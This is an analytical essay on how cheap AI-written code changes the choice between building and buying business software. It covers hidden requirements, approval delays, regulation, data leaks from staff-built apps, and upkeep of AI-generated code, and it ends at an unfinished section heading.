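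Tasks move between general-purpose tools and dedicated software. Once many people do a task often, in the same way, with money and risk attached, the company needs security, an audit trail and someone accountable, so it pays for a dedicated system. The accounting firm PwC hires three or four thousand graduates a year and manages them with dedicated software, while a firm that hires five can use email and Google Sheets. Tasks also move back to simpler tools. A consultant told Evans that half of their jobs consisted of telling Excel users to get a database, and the other half of telling database users to go back to Excel.

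Evans expects AI to change when a firm moves from a spreadsheet to dedicated software. A growing company might keep its spreadsheet for longer because AI makes it easier to manage, ask Claude for a small tool, or find a new product that also solves a problem it hadn't noticed. On this view, the clerk's private list of unapproved invoices would suit a home-made tool, while the rule about who may release the money belongs in dedicated software.

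Jason Fried, whose company 37signals sells the project-management product Basecamp, doubts that most small firms want a tool of their own. In *A bespoke software revolution?* he describes a three-person accounting firm overloaded with client paperwork, whose owners "want the paperwork gone, not a new system to maintain." Fried thinks most people only tolerate computers, and that the enthusiasm for bespoke software comes from people who already love making it. He compares coding tools to a powerful excavator, which doesn't turn a homeowner into a contractor. He concedes that a few outliers will build real systems, but says nearly all of them will be people who had dabbled in software before.

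Fried has products to sell, but his description of the accountants is plausible. How far it applies depends on a firm's size, because a firm needs only one dabbler. If one person in fifty is a dabbler, a three-person firm has about a 6 percent chance of employing one, and an 80-person wholesaler has about an 80 percent chance. The wholesaler evidently had one, since somebody wrote its delivery spreadsheet, but that person has left, and Fried's point about responsibility applies to any successor.

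### Why requirements are hard to state

Suppose the clerk does see the problem and tries to describe the tool. The written rule is to pay when the invoice, order and delivery note agree. In practice the clerk also pays one supplier whose totals are always off by a few cents, and queries another whose totals always match because that supplier copies them from the order. The clerk may never have thought of these habits as rules.

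The philosopher Michael Polanyi called such knowledge tacit. Most swimmers, for example, don't know that they stay afloat partly by never quite emptying their lungs. The anthropologist Lucy Suchman (1983) observed an accounts payable procedure and argued that written procedures don't include the work of carrying them out, because staff have to find out what the procedure means in each case.

Eric von Hippel's *"Sticky Information" and the Locus of Problem Solving* (1994) defines the stickiness of a piece of information as the extra spending needed to move it to a particular place in a form that a particular person can use. Information can be sticky because it is tacit, because there is a lot of it, or because the recipient lacks the background to use it. It can also be hard to tell in advance which details matter. One scientist, discussing how to copy a gravity-wave detector, imagined the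 copy failing because nobody had mentioned that the technician always weighed down the glued parts with an issue of *Physical Review*.

Moving information can be expensive even when both sides cooperate. Von Hippel cites a 1977 study of 26 international technology transfers, in which passing on the know-how made up between 2 and 59 percent of a project's cost, averaging 19 percent. Those projects transferred industrial processes, so the figures are only a loose guide to office software.

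Departments also use different names for the same thing. Sam (2026), in *The Enterprise AI Building Gap*, describes two days in which 16 staff of an advertising technology company built internal tools with AI. One system called the person running a campaign an "account manager" and another used "client services". They also had different names for the campaign ID, and their records didn't join cleanly. Sam spent more time working out which table held the right data, and waiting for a colleague to combine tables, than working on the program.

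The usual evidence that poor requirements cause software projects to fail is the Chaos Report, a long-running industry survey with serious design flaws. *Naming the Pain in Requirements Engineering* (Méndez Fernández, Wagner and colleagues, 2016) points out those flaws and offers a better survey, of 228 companies in ten countries. Respondents named incomplete or hidden requirements most often, followed by poor communication between the project team and the customer. Requirements that kept changing came fourth, but they came first when the researchers ranked problems by how often each had led to failure, according to *Supporting Requirements Engineering Research that Industry Needs* (2017), a short account of the same research.

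The survey records the opinions of people who build software for others, and they may prefer to blame the customer's requirements rather than their own work. It also predates coding agents. Even so, changing requirements should cause less trouble when a rewrite takes an afternoon, but hidden requirements do as much damage as before until someone finds them.

### Moving the work to the clerk

If information is costly to move, it can be cheaper to move the work to where the information is. Von Hippel's example is the custom computer chip. Customers used to explain what they needed, and the manufacturer designed a chip, built an expensive prototype and sent it over for testing, often repeating this several times. Manufacturers later built their factories' limits into design software, and customers began designing the chips themselves.

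Von Hippel explains why the manufacturer, rather than the customer, made its knowledge portable. Every customer needs the same facts about the factory, while information about one customer's needs is useful only for that customer. If *n* customers need the manufacturer's knowledge, its incentive to package that knowledge is *n* times that of any single customer. *Shifting Innovation to Users Via Toolkits* (von Hippel and Katz) describes manufacturers that have stopped trying to understand users' needs in detail and give them design tools instead. The same reasoning applies to coding agents. An AI company packages general programming skill once for millions of users, while the way a wholesaler's suppliers round their totals matters only to that wholesaler.

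Having users design their own tools has a drawback, because people who repeatedly solve a kind of problem often get better at it. Von Hippel's *Economics of Product Development by Users* treats that as the argument for giving the work to specialists, and "sticky" local information, which is hard to transfer, as the argument for leaving it with users. An AI agent reduces specialists' advantage in writing code, but perhaps not in noticing what a description of the problem leaves out.

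When invoices are clean, the clerk can specify, without a specialist's help, a page that lists unpaid invoices by due date, flags duplicates, compares the three documents and reminds approvers. If the page removed all 40 hours of that work each month, it would save $43,200 over three years at $30 an hour.

The 60 hours of exceptions, by contrast, require information from several departments. Warehouse staff know whether the four valves were missing or broken, purchasing knows whether the supplier agreed a new price by phone, and transport knows whether the freight charge is due. Sales knows that a customer is waiting for the valves and that this is a bad week to annoy the supplier. Accounts knows how much cash the firm has. The clerk therefore has no advantage under von Hippel's theory. When several places hold sticky information, he expects the work to shuttle between them, or people to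 divide it into parts that each depend on one place. The warehouse could build a page for recording shortages and purchasing another for agreed prices, but everyone would first have to agree whether "received" means unloaded or counted.

Some of the rules the tool needs can't be written down yet, because the wholesaler hasn't chosen them. In this case, accounts may want to withhold the whole payment until the supplier corrects the invoice, purchasing may want to pay for 96 valves, and sales may want to pay for 100 and dispute the difference later.

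### Letting a model ask the questions

An AI model can interview the people who do the work, so they don't have to write a specification. Forrester's *When Code Is Free, What's Left To Sell?* describes the managing director of a 70-person consumer electronics firm in Hong Kong, who is replacing all his rented software with tools that AI agents write. He asked his HR manager to spend two hours telling Claude how attendance, leave, onboarding and reporting worked. Claude turned the conversation into requirements and a list of tasks, which OpenAI's coding agent Codex used to build the software. The firm had a working HR system 48 hours later.

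The director is saving tens of thousands of dollars a month in licences and transaction fees across all the software he has replaced. Forrester thinks the larger gain is speed, since the tools match how the firm works. Its analyst also calls him unusual because he can see his company as a set of workflows, decisions and handoffs, and few organisations see their own work that clearly. The account comes from one meeting with an enthusiast and doesn't cover how well the HR system has worked since. An interview also suited this job because in a firm of 70 one HR manager can know nearly all of the process.

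A benchmark from the freelance marketplace Upwork and two universities gives a better idea of how much an interview adds. *SWE-Clar* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses 100 real software jobs for which clients had paid at least $4,000 each. An agent received an incomplete request and could question a second AI model, which played the client and had the full requirements. The agent then had to build the software without further help and pass every test. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna succeeded on 6 percent of the jobs without asking questions, 49 percent after interviewing the client, and 75 percent with the full requirements from the start. The interview therefore closed 62 percent of the gap between having the incomplete request and having the full requirements. GPT-6 Astra did best of the nine models, with 67 percent after an interview.

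Those are large gains from conversation alone, but the simulated client had an answer to every question, which a real clerk wouldn't have. In the original jobs, an average of 69 percent of the requirements that clients left out of their first request emerged in the first quarter of the time between the first and last messages. Nearly a third emerged later, and the wholesaler would have to allow for such late requirements after a two-hour interview.

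Models have also been poor at asking about requirements that users don't mention. In *ReqElicitGym* (Jin, Jin and colleagues, 2026), seven models interviewed simulated users who wanted websites. The best, DeepSeek V3.2, uncovered 32 percent of the unstated requirements, and the models found almost none that concerned visual style. GPT-5.2 used nearly all of its 20 permitted questions but uncovered only 13 percent. These models are older than the ones in SWE-Clar, and newer ones probably ask better questions. Some of the weakness is also easy to fix. *From Chat to Interview*, by many of the same researchers, gave the interviewer a structured checklist that led it from broad aspects of a website to details such as how to sort search results. With the checklist, the interviewer uncovered up to 33 percent more than earlier methods. A 33 percent gain would raise DeepSeek's score to about 43 percent.

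Evans's harder case is a need the worker doesn't see. Sivakumar, Lochner and colleagues tested whether a model could infer such needs from what people say about their work (*LLM-Based Discovery of Latent Requirements from Stakeholder Conversations*, 2026). They gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 the transcripts of twelve interviews of about an hour each at the cybersecurity company eSentire, and a list of the company's tools. In one team's description of how it assessed its analysts, the model found that someone spent two hours per analyst each month listening to recorded calls, and it proposed screening the calls automatically.

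The model produced 104 such ideas. Two eSentire experts, neither of them an author, rated each one and, on average, judged that 75 percent would save time. They also found many of the ideas new. These are opinions about tools that nobody had built, and the experts agreed only moderately. In about half of their comments they complained of missing technical detail, and in another 22 percent they said the idea depended on access to particular data. The model also relied on descriptions that skilled interviewers had drawn out. Still, the result counts against the view that only a person with a builder's instincts can spot an overlooked task.

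The wholesaler could use a model to interview each of its five departments for two hours, which would take ten hours of staff time, or $300. The model's output could show that the warehouse and accounts mean different things by "received", which might have taken a human analyst weeks to discover. It would also include three incompatible answers about the 96 valves.

### Learning by trying a version

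People often find it easier to criticise a tool than to describe the one they need. Von Hippel recounts how a British retailer asked a Danish bakery for a new frozen cake. The bakery posted samples, the retailer baked and tasted them, and they reached an acceptable cake after five rounds in three months. A written specification would have been little help, because the cake was for a type of social gathering that Danes don't hold.

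Programmers have worked in a similar way, called rapid prototyping, since at least the 1980s. *User Learning, "Sticky Information," and User-Based Design* (von Hippel, 1995) gives a further reason for it. Users' needs often change quickly because they learn by using the product, so even an accurate specification can soon be wrong.

Sam describes an account manager who watched her colleagues build a dashboard and commented as they worked. When they showed her a chart of how several campaigns were spending their budgets over time, she told them that an account manager wouldn't understand it and only needed to know whether each campaign was on pace. Sam says having her in the room fundamentally changed what they built. A round of prototyping used to take weeks, but an agent can now redraw a page like this while the user waits.

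A trial only reveals the cases that come up during it. If a supplier sends one unusual rebate invoice a year, a two-week trial has about a 4 percent chance of including it. Running the prototype on all of last year's invoices would include the rebate. But the old records show what the wholesaler paid and often not why, so somebody still has to explain each mismatch between the prototype's result and the actual payment.

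Prototypes can help with the undecided rule as well. An agent could build one version that withholds payment for short deliveries and another that pays for what arrived, then run both on last year's records. The five departments would then argue over actual sums and named suppliers, and might settle sooner. They would still have to judge how much a supplier's goodwill is worth.

### Hiring someone to look

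To find tasks that a firm's own staff don't notice, Evans suggests the forward-deployed engineer, a supplier's engineer who works inside a customer's organisation. Someone who builds software and knows what AI can do can walk around a law firm and see opportunities that the lawyers miss. *What are Forward Deployed Engineers, and why are they so in demand?* (Orosz, 2025) traces the role to the data company Palantir, which until 2016 had more of these engineers than ordinary software engineers. They alternate between the customer's teams and the supplier's product teams, so what they learn on site can also improve the product.

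AI companies are spending heavily on forward deployed engineers. Nazarova (2026), in *Forward deployed engineers*, counts more than 7,300 US job postings for the role in the first nine months of 2026. Amazon's cloud business has announced a $1 billion organisation to place thousands of engineers with customers, according to TechRadar's *Who really needs Forward Deployed Engineers around AI?*. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, cites a Wall Street Journal report that Anthropic and two investment firms have formed Ode, which has about 160 engineers and belongs to a $1.5 billion joint venture. Companies that sell access to models would have little reason to pay for this if customers reliably found good uses on their own. *How Organizations Use AI* (2026), which studies firms' use of ChatGPT, similarly argues that access isn't enough and that firms have to discover where the technology is valuable.

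A small firm may not be able to afford the help. At $150 an hour, the higher of the rates used for the tracker, two weeks of an engineer's time costs $12,000. The tracker, built and maintained at that rate, would leave the wholesaler only about $4,100 better off over three years, enough to pay an engineer for about 27 hours of looking for problems. Halving the 60 hours spent on invoice exceptions would be worth $32,400 over three years. After the engineer's fee, $20,400 would remain for building and running the tool, which isn't enough if the tool costs $24,000, as the tracker would. The visit makes sense if the engineer finds several problems at once, or if a larger company can use one solution for hundreds of clerks.

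The supplier's engineer also has a reason to find problems that the supplier's product can solve. Even the model at eSentire showed a similar bias, and in about 7 percent of their comments the experts said that ordinary software would do the job without AI. The cheapest fix for the wholesaler's invoices may be to ask the supplier that always adds freight to stop doing so, but an engineer could not bill much for suggesting that.

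An engineer who talked to all five departments might well propose paying suppliers based on delivery records. Unlike the clerk's page, that change would require the warehouse to count every delivery on the day it arrives, purchasing to record every agreed price, and forty suppliers to accept payments that don't match their invoices. The engineer can show that the change would work, but only the wholesaler's director can order it.

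## Getting permission to build and to connect

Few people in a large company have as much authority as the wholesaler's director. Someone who wants even a much smaller change than a new way of paying suppliers needs several colleagues to agree.

Suppose a distributor with 5,000 employees receives 6,000 invoices a month, ten times as many as the wholesaler. An analyst in its accounts department uses a coding agent to build the invoice-matching page that the wholesaler's clerk wanted, and finishes in four hours, testing with invented invoices. The page works, but the department can't use it until it can read real invoices.

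### Who can refuse

The orders are in the purchasing system, the deliveries in the warehouse system and the invoices in the ledger. *Why Enterprises Struggle to Adopt AI*, a practitioner's running list of obstacles, points out that a system may have both a technical owner, who can approve the connection, and a business owner, who has to decide about the data and the risk. For three systems, the analyst may therefore need approval from six people. The ledger's owners have good reasons to hesitate, because an inefficient query could slow the ledger for everyone at month end, and a page that can write to it could corrupt the accounts. They could instead offer a nightly copy of the data, which would be enough for a list of unpaid invoices.

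The security team has reason to distrust the code. TechTarget reports that the security company IOActive tested samples of AI-generated code in 2026 and found exploitable flaws in 31.6 percent of them. If each home-made tool independently carried that risk, there would be a 98 percent chance that at least one in a batch of ten was exploitable. Internal tools may differ from IOActive's samples, and a flaw is harder to exploit in a page that only signed-in staff can open. An auditor would also object if the analyst could both edit the matching rule and release payments, because the analyst could then pay a supplier that doesn't exist. Somebody else has to control changes to the page.

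Privacy lawyers get involved because some suppliers are sole traders, whose invoices show names, home addresses and bank details. They will want to know whether an AI model ever receives these. The analyst used invented invoices, so the AI company saw no personal data while the agent was writing the code. If the finished page sends each invoice to a model to be read, the distributor needs a lawful basis under the EU's data protection law (GDPR), a contract that governs how the AI company processes the data, and safeguards if the data leave Europe. *Why Enterprises Struggle to Adopt AI* notes that an AI company's promise to retain nothing doesn't settle any of these questions. It also describes firms that keep agents away from system logs because a log may contain a customer's e-mail address that a developer forgot to remove. This policy is defensible, but it prevents agents from diagnosing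 faults in running software, which may be the most valuable work they could do.

A manager then has to find small sums for hosting and someone's time, and the IT department has to agree to run the page. IT may still refuse, because staff will call IT when the page fails, even though IT didn't write it.

Finally, buyers would start getting reminders to approve invoices, and the warehouse would have to record short deliveries by a deadline. Evans says many workflows worth automating involve 50 or 500 people across five departments, three systems of record and four regulatory regimes. In his example, accounts payable, someone with a great idea can't change how everybody else works, so the change becomes "a purchase, and a decision, and an 18-month sales process". Writing the code cheaply in-house removes the purchase and perhaps some of the selling, but the company still has to decide. A warehouse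 manager who has to pay overtime for same-day counting, while the accounts department's budget gets the savings, can reasonably say no until somebody senior moves money into the warehouse's budget.

### Four hours inside four weeks

*AI Doesn't Have a Coding Problem. Enterprises Have a Permission Problem* describes a hypothetical recipe website that wants to add a "vegan" badge to its recipes. Data scientists write the rule that classifies recipes, one team of engineers makes the result available to other programs, another updates the search index and a third adds the badge to the page. An agent could do a workable version of all four jobs in hours, but the feature still takes weeks because each team owns its part. In the essay's general example, a feature needs four hours of engineering and four weeks of coordination.

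Four weeks contain 160 working hours, so writing the code instantly would shorten the job by at most 2.5 percent. It would save no time if the analyst wrote the code while waiting for answers.

Suppose the distributor takes five working days to grant access to the three systems, five for the security review, three for privacy and legal checks, two for budget and hosting, and five to get the departments to agree. These figures are invented, but they add up to the four weeks. If the company did the first four steps at the same time, they would take five days instead of 15, and the total would fall from 20 days to ten. That would save 20 times as much time as instant code would. The real gain would be smaller, because the security team can't finish until the owners settle which data the page will receive.

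According to *Why Enterprises Struggle to Adopt AI*, Clare Liguori has described large products at Amazon that used to take nine to twelve months to build, plus two months to decide on and two to approve for launch. When building takes one or two months, the total falls from 13 to 16 months to five or six, a cut of just over 60 percent. Deciding and approving, which used to take less than a third of the total time, then take at least two-thirds.

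Faster coding therefore shortens big projects a great deal but barely shortens small ones, unless firms also approve small ones faster. This weakens the case that generative AI will change how firms adopt custom software, because firms with few programmers are most likely to attempt small internal tools.

### What a bank has to show

If the distributor were a bank or an insurer in the EU, some of these steps would be legal duties. The Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has applied to most EU financial firms since January 2025. It makes a firm's management body ultimately responsible for technology risk and requires the firm to keep an inventory of its systems and what depends on them. Firms must record, test, assess, approve and verify changes to those systems in a controlled way. They must also test the systems that support critical or important functions at least once a year.

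The European Commission's detailed rules under DORA go further in two ways that affect home-made tools. The people who approve a change must be independent of those who request it and carry it out. The firm's software development procedures must also cover systems that staff outside the IT department develop, in proportion to the risk.

A bank analyst who wrote the invoice page in four hours would therefore need an entry in the inventory, evidence of testing and approval from someone outside the project, and a supervisor could ask to see all three. A page that lists due dates needs much less evidence than one that releases money. An agent could draft most of the paperwork and run the tests, but the bank would still need an independent approver. If bank staff build a tool in secret, that is a compliance failure even if the tool never leaks anything.

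DORA also covers suppliers, so buying doesn't remove the burden. A bank must keep a register of its contracts for technology services and plan how to leave any supplier that supports a critical function. The advantage of buying, as Klotz argued, is that the vendor has already assembled much of the documentation.

DORA sets no minimum time for approving a change, so if a bank takes four months to approve a list of due dates, most of the delay comes from its own procedures.

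### Building without asking

Staff who don't want to wait can build a tool without telling anyone. Software that staff use or build without the IT department's approval is called shadow IT. The wholesaler has no IT department, but if it did, its old delivery spreadsheet would probably count as shadow IT.

*The build vs. buy shift* (McKeon) reports a survey of 817 people who build software at work, about a third of them professional developers. Sixty percent had built something outside IT oversight in the past year, and 25 percent did so frequently. Retool, which ran the survey in late 2025, sells a platform for building internal tools under IT's control, and its customers were among the respondents. Because all the respondents already build software, the 60 percent figure doesn't show how many employees in general do this. The figure is also broad, since it counts any tool, workflow or automation.

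Retool asked 488 of the respondents who had gone around IT why they did it. The most common reason, given by 31 percent, was that they could build faster than IT. Another 18 percent said IT's process was too slow and 10 percent said IT had no capacity, so speed or capacity accounts for 59 percent of the answers. The rest mostly complained about the official products. In the whole survey, 64 percent of respondents were senior managers or above, so many of the people avoiding approval probably have some say over the approval process.

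The same survey offers some evidence that permission is not the main obstacle. When builders explained why AI-written software had not reached daily use, 23 percent blamed a lack of technical knowledge, 22 percent blamed faulty code, and only 17 percent blamed missing IT approval. McKeon calls that last figure deceptively low, because people who never ask for permission can't be refused it. That's plausible, but it also means approval rules stop fewer tools than they appear to.

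Some of these tools have leaked data. In May 2026 the security company Red Access reported finding 380,000 publicly accessible web pages, applications and other items made with the AI app builders Lovable, Base44 and Replit and the hosting service Netlify. News reports differ on how many exposed sensitive data. Axios' *AI vibe-coding apps leak sensitive data* (2026) says about 5,000 contained sensitive corporate data. The Hacker News' *What 2,000 Exposed Vibe-Coded Apps Reveal* (2026) says about 5,000 looked corporate and more than 2,000 of those held sensitive data. PPC Land's *vibe coded apps are exposing corporate and personal data* also puts the number exposing private data at close to 2,000, about half a percent of everything Red Access found.

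Axios checked several of the applications itself and found a Brazilian bank's internal financial information, a list of a health company's active clinical trials and a British cabinet supplier's unredacted conversations with customers. Researchers traced part of the problem to default settings that made applications public. Replit's chief executive answered that users choose whether an application is public, and a Base44 spokesperson said the owners of two of the supposedly exposed applications had made them public on purpose.

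Safer default settings haven't solved the problem. With ChatGPT Sites, the OpenAI feature that turns a few prompts into a hosted application, only the owner and the workspace's administrators can see a new site at first. *Your CRM Data Is One Search Away* (Melzer, 2026) describes a search in November that found 16,666 of these sites, 77 percent of them open to anyone. The share among all ChatGPT Sites is probably lower, because the search covered web archives, public code and search engines, where private sites are less likely to turn up. Many of the open sites may also have been meant for the public. The researchers, whose company sells protection against data leaks, confirmed by hand that 27 organisations were exposing data, including a freight forwarder whose site showed 1,185 customer quotes.

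Melzer gives two causes. Some people make a dashboard public because that lets a colleague or client see it. Others add a log-in screen that protects nothing, because the application sends its data to the visitor's browser before the screen appears. A security reviewer would probably notice this, but a sales representative has no reason to know it.

The best-documented case involved a program for sending e-mail, not a web application. On 25 April 2026 Bee Cheng Hiang, a Singaporean food company, exposed more than 95,000 customers' e-mail addresses (Chee 2026, *Bee Cheng Hiang customers’ e-mail addresses exposed*). An employee had asked an AI tool for a program to send a mass e-mail in batches but had not told it to hide the recipients from one another. The program addressed each message to 1,000 people. Moving a couple of brackets in the code would have sent each customer a separate message.

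Singapore's data protection regulator blamed human error rather than the AI tool. The employee had tested the program by reading its activity log and never looked at a test e-mail, which would have revealed the mistake. No supervisor reviewed the work, and the company had no policy on using AI tools. The regulator found no evidence that anyone misused the addresses. The company now sends tests to dummy accounts first and has at least two employees check every bulk mailing.

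A firm can weigh the cost of waiting against such losses. If the analyst's page saves ten times as much work as the wholesaler's version, it saves 400 hours a month, so at $30 an hour a four-week delay costs about $11,000. *Shadow AI is already inside your company* (Adebayo, 2026) cites an IBM finding that shadow AI, meaning AI tools used without approval, added $670,000 to the cost of a data breach. If a review could prevent a loss of roughly that size, it would need to lower the chance of a breach by about 1.7 percentage points to cover the cost of the delay. IBM's figure isn't specific to home-made applications, and the calculation leaves out the reviewers' pay. But it suggests that a four-week delay is worth the cost for a page full of suppliers' bank details and not for one that holds nothing sensitive.

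### Ways to shorten the wait

One proposal is to approve a platform once and let staff build on it. McKeon argues that new applications on a platform like Retool's take on the company's existing access rules, and cites Harmonic, a start-up that runs 33 internal applications this way. Lequin's data team could similarly rely on its database's existing rules about who could see what. If a platform let the distributor skip the steps for access, security, budget and hosting, later tools would need only eight of the 20 days. An owner who is free to make a site public can still undo a safe default, as the leaks from ChatGPT Sites show. On Enterprise plans, administrators have to turn on public publishing before anyone can use it.

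Another proposal is to let the team that would suffer the consequences accept the risk itself. *Why Enterprises Struggle to Adopt AI* describes firms where a single security committee reviews every request to connect an agent to another system. The author estimates that the committee takes months and that a team deciding for itself would take days, but describes team approval as something that doesn't exist yet.

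But a team rarely bears all the consequences of what it builds. At Bee Cheng Hiang, customers lost their privacy, and under Singapore's law the whole company could have been fined S$1 million or 10 percent of its local turnover, whichever was higher. One site that Melzer describes revealed, through a supplier's sales pitch, which stores a European retail chain planned to close. The supplier's team could happily have accepted that risk. Review by the team makes more sense when the data concern nobody else, as with a chart of its own machines' running times.

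In an owner-run firm, one person can decide. David Heinemeier Hansson, Fried's business partner at 37signals, argues that big companies aren't shipping software noticeably faster with agents because every decision passes through too many people. He says only people who direct the agents themselves make very large gains. The Hong Kong electronics firm whose director had a working HR system within 48 hours fits his description.

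McKeon's account is the closest thing to evidence that any of these arrangements is faster, but it comes from a single enthusiast and gives no approval times from before and after a firm adopts a platform. A company that records when each request arrives and when someone answers it could easily measure them.

The wholesaler's director could approve the delivery tracker in an afternoon. First, the director could ask a colleague to open the page on a phone that isn't signed in. This takes a minute and would show whether the page is open to the public, but not whether a log-in screen protects the data behind it. A large firm's IT department would also ask who will repair the tracker when a supplier changes its e-mails, and the director should have that person's name before approving it.

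## Keeping a home-built tool running

Suppose the wholesaler's director names the warehouse manager, who had the agent build the delivery tracker, as the person responsible for it. The work begins on the day the sales staff first open the page:

- Fixing faults. One supplier's dates appear a month late, and someone has to notice, trace the cause and correct it.
- Patching components. The tracker relies on free packages of other people's code, for jobs such as reading spreadsheets. When one turns out to have a security hole, someone has to install the repaired version and check that the tracker still works.
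- Following changes elsewhere. A supplier redesigns its emails, the vendor of the order system renames a field, or a new privacy rule limits how long the wholesaler may keep customers' names.
- Answering users. A new salesperson needs a log-in, and another wants to know why an order is missing.
- Adding features. Staff who like the list of late orders will ask for a version that emails the customers too.
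- Retiring the tool. When a purchased system takes over the job, someone has to save the records people still need, cancel the server and withdraw the tracker's access to the order records.

The earlier cost comparison included two hours a month for all this work, or 24 hours a year. If each of the forty suppliers changes its emails once every two years, the manager has to make 20 repairs a year. At half an hour each, those repairs take ten hours, which leaves 14 for the other five jobs.

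### When the builder leaves

The tracker replaced a spreadsheet whose author had left the company, and the manager could leave too. If that happens, the successor can ask an agent to explain the code. This is an improvement because understanding an existing program used to take about 30 percent of maintenance time, by Glass's estimate.

When the manager leaves, the firm may also lose access and knowledge that the tracker depends on. The hosting account may be in the manager's name, and the tracker may read the order records through the manager's log-in, so it would stop working the day the wholesaler closes that account. The manager also knew that one supplier's "delivery date" is the day the goods leave its factory. If nobody wrote that down, the code contains an unexplained rule that adds four days to that supplier's dates, and the successor might well have the agent remove it as a mistake.

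A consultant who helps firms adopt AI describes a similar gap in *AI did not eliminate software maintenance*. The head of data at a listed media company was pleased with how much his colleagues were building but overwhelmed when the consultant asked who would maintain it all. The consultant argues that an experiment becomes software as soon as a second person depends on it. Before calling a tool a success, a firm should check that someone besides the builder can find and run it, that staff can see who owns it, and that the owner can see what it did and where it failed. Corrections should also carry over to every later run, and someone should know how to pause or delete the tool.

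The consultant cites Airtable, which sells a platform for building business applications, as a good example. During a 60-day programme, 435 of its roughly 700 employees built AI agents for their work and listed them in a shared registry. One person ran the programme, and a captain in each department passed on what colleagues learned. A registry lets a firm find the tools a departing employee leaves behind, but 60 days is too short to show whether anyone maintains them.

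With 80 people, the wholesaler doesn't need captains. It could have a colleague make one real change to the tracker while the manager is still there to help, which would reveal most of the missing passwords and unwritten rules in an afternoon.

Another option is to adopt an open-source program and share the upkeep with its other users. But many of the newer ones depend on very few people. In a small sample of open-source alternatives to commercial products, Malo and colleagues found a median of 4 contributors for newer projects and 167 for those created before ChatGPT. They warn that the older projects have had more time to recruit, so the difference may not be due to AI, and that it doesn't show which projects will last. Still, relying on a project with four contributors is risky for a firm whatever the project's age, because if one leaves, the project loses a quarter of the people who know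 its code.

### How AI-written code ages

The successor's workload also depends on the state of the code. *Speed at the Cost of Quality* (He, Miller and colleagues, 2025) compared 806 GitHub projects that adopted Cursor, an AI code editor, with 1,380 similar projects that did not. The study dated each adoption, mostly between August 2024 and March 2025, by the first Cursor settings file in the project. It then measured how far the adopters departed from the path they would have taken without Cursor, as estimated from the other projects.

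Adopters added three to five times as many lines of code in the first month, but the gain was gone after two months. Warnings from programs that scan code for likely faults rose by 30 percent and stayed up. Complexity, a measure of how hard the logic is to follow, also rose and stayed up. The increase is 42 percent in the main results but 25 percent in a passage in the discussion.

The researchers suspect that the extra speed disappeared because many developers grew frustrated with Cursor and used it less. Bad code seems an unlikely cause, because they estimate that complexity would have had to rise by about 300 percent to cancel the gain. Much of the decline in quality came from the projects getting bigger. After allowing for that growth, the researchers found no significant effect on warnings and about 9 percent more complexity. A firm that lets staff build freely should therefore expect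 more code to maintain, but only slightly worse code.

Later studies follow changes made by more independent agents, and their results conflict. *Not All Agents Are Equal* (Kraishan, 2026) tracked 26,283 merged changes in popular public projects for 90 days. Developers reverted, or withdrew, 11.5 percent of people's changes, 6.1 percent of those from OpenAI's Codex and 14.5 percent of those from Devin. Changes by Copilot, Cursor and Claude Code did no better or worse than people's. Kraishan concludes that the feared debt did not appear within the 90 days. But the changes date from before August 2025, and users may have given Codex easier jobs.

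*To What Extent Does Agent-generated Code Require Maintenance?* (Sawada, Yamaguchi and colleagues, 2026) compared 508 files created by agents with 508 created by people in the same projects. Over at least six months, developers changed the agents' files less often, and 12 percent of those changes were bug fixes, against 17 percent for the files people created. The researchers caution that developers may have left some files alone because they found the code hard to understand or because nobody was using it.

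Xia and Miller found the opposite for bugs in *Do These Violent Delights Have Violent Ends?* (2026), which followed every line added to 182 projects between May 2025 and May 2026. Overall, developers and agents rewrote or deleted agents' lines at about the same rate as people's, but they changed agents' lines to fix bugs at a 49 percent higher rate (interval from 5 to 112 percent). After 180 days, bug fixes had altered 4.0 percent of agents' lines and 2.7 percent of people's. Agents also introduced severe security weaknesses at one and a half times the human rate per line of code. Kraishan, however, found that agents' changes were less likely than people's to contain a suspicious pattern.

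Some of this disagreement comes from method. *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code* (Rahman, Begoug and Shihab, 2026) analyses 854,139 lines from 215 projects in 88 ways, varying choices such as whether to count lines or whole pull requests. Code from agents that a developer supervises, mostly Copilot, lasted at least as long as human code in nearly every version. For Devin, which works alone, 15 of 22 analyses showed developers changing its code sooner than human code when the researchers treated every line as independent. Only three did once they accounted for one commit often changing many lines in the same project. When they repeated Xia and Miller's design on their own data, the extra bug fixing depended on how they identified bug fixes.

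On this evidence, AI-written code probably needs somewhat more repair than human code in some projects, and no more in others. Review may explain part of the difference between projects. Xia and Miller estimate that the upkeep of agents' code, relative to human code, would be about 1.75 times as high in a project that reviewed nothing as in one that reviewed everything. The interval runs from almost no difference to a threefold one, and projects that review more may also differ in other ways. Nobody reviewed the tracker's code, so the wholesaler's case matches the unreviewed project, where the estimated upkeep is higher.

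A programmer who takes over a tool built with AI should be able to maintain it. *Echoes of AI* (2025) describes an experiment with 151 participants, most of them professionals, in which developers extended programs they had not written, without using AI. Those who inherited code written with an AI assistant took about as long as those who inherited code written without one, and their work was of similar quality.

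### Archie

The studies of code over time all use public projects. One of the few detailed accounts of an internal tool is about Archie, which prepares salespeople at Lucid Software for customer meetings. Cabral (2026), in *Build vs. buy in the age of AI*, interviewed Ben Nelson, the product manager who built it. The article appeared on the website of airfocus, a product Lucid sells to companies, so the publisher has some interest in promoting buying over building.

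Nelson first looked at products including Gong and ZoomInfo. He thought they would get Lucid 50 to 60 percent of the way to what it needed, because none could be tailored closely enough to the company's own sales and usage data. He had Archie combine those data with marketing material, then suggest topics and rank recommendations for each customer.

Archie calls a language model every time it runs, and a trial with 30 people cost hundreds of dollars a week. At $300 a week, the tool would cost about $43 a month per person, more than the $25 subscription in the earlier example. Nelson then had to spend time testing cheaper models before he could offer Archie to more staff.

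Lucid's data team had reviewed Archie's original database queries, which were about 50 lines long. As Nelson added features, the AI added queries, until there were nearly 5,000 lines. He said that without the team's intervention there would have been "zero accuracy, zero confidence" in the results. A salesperson has no way to tell a wrong usage figure from a right one.

Cabral says a single product manager can make a prototype, but a company-wide version needs a team of at least eight and two dedicated engineering teams. Nelson still thinks Archie was worth building because of the sales it could bring, though he gives no figure for them. He can't predict what state the code will be in after a year and 50 enhancements. He called maintenance "the biggest unknown" and said Lucid was knowingly taking that risk.

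### What earlier waves left behind

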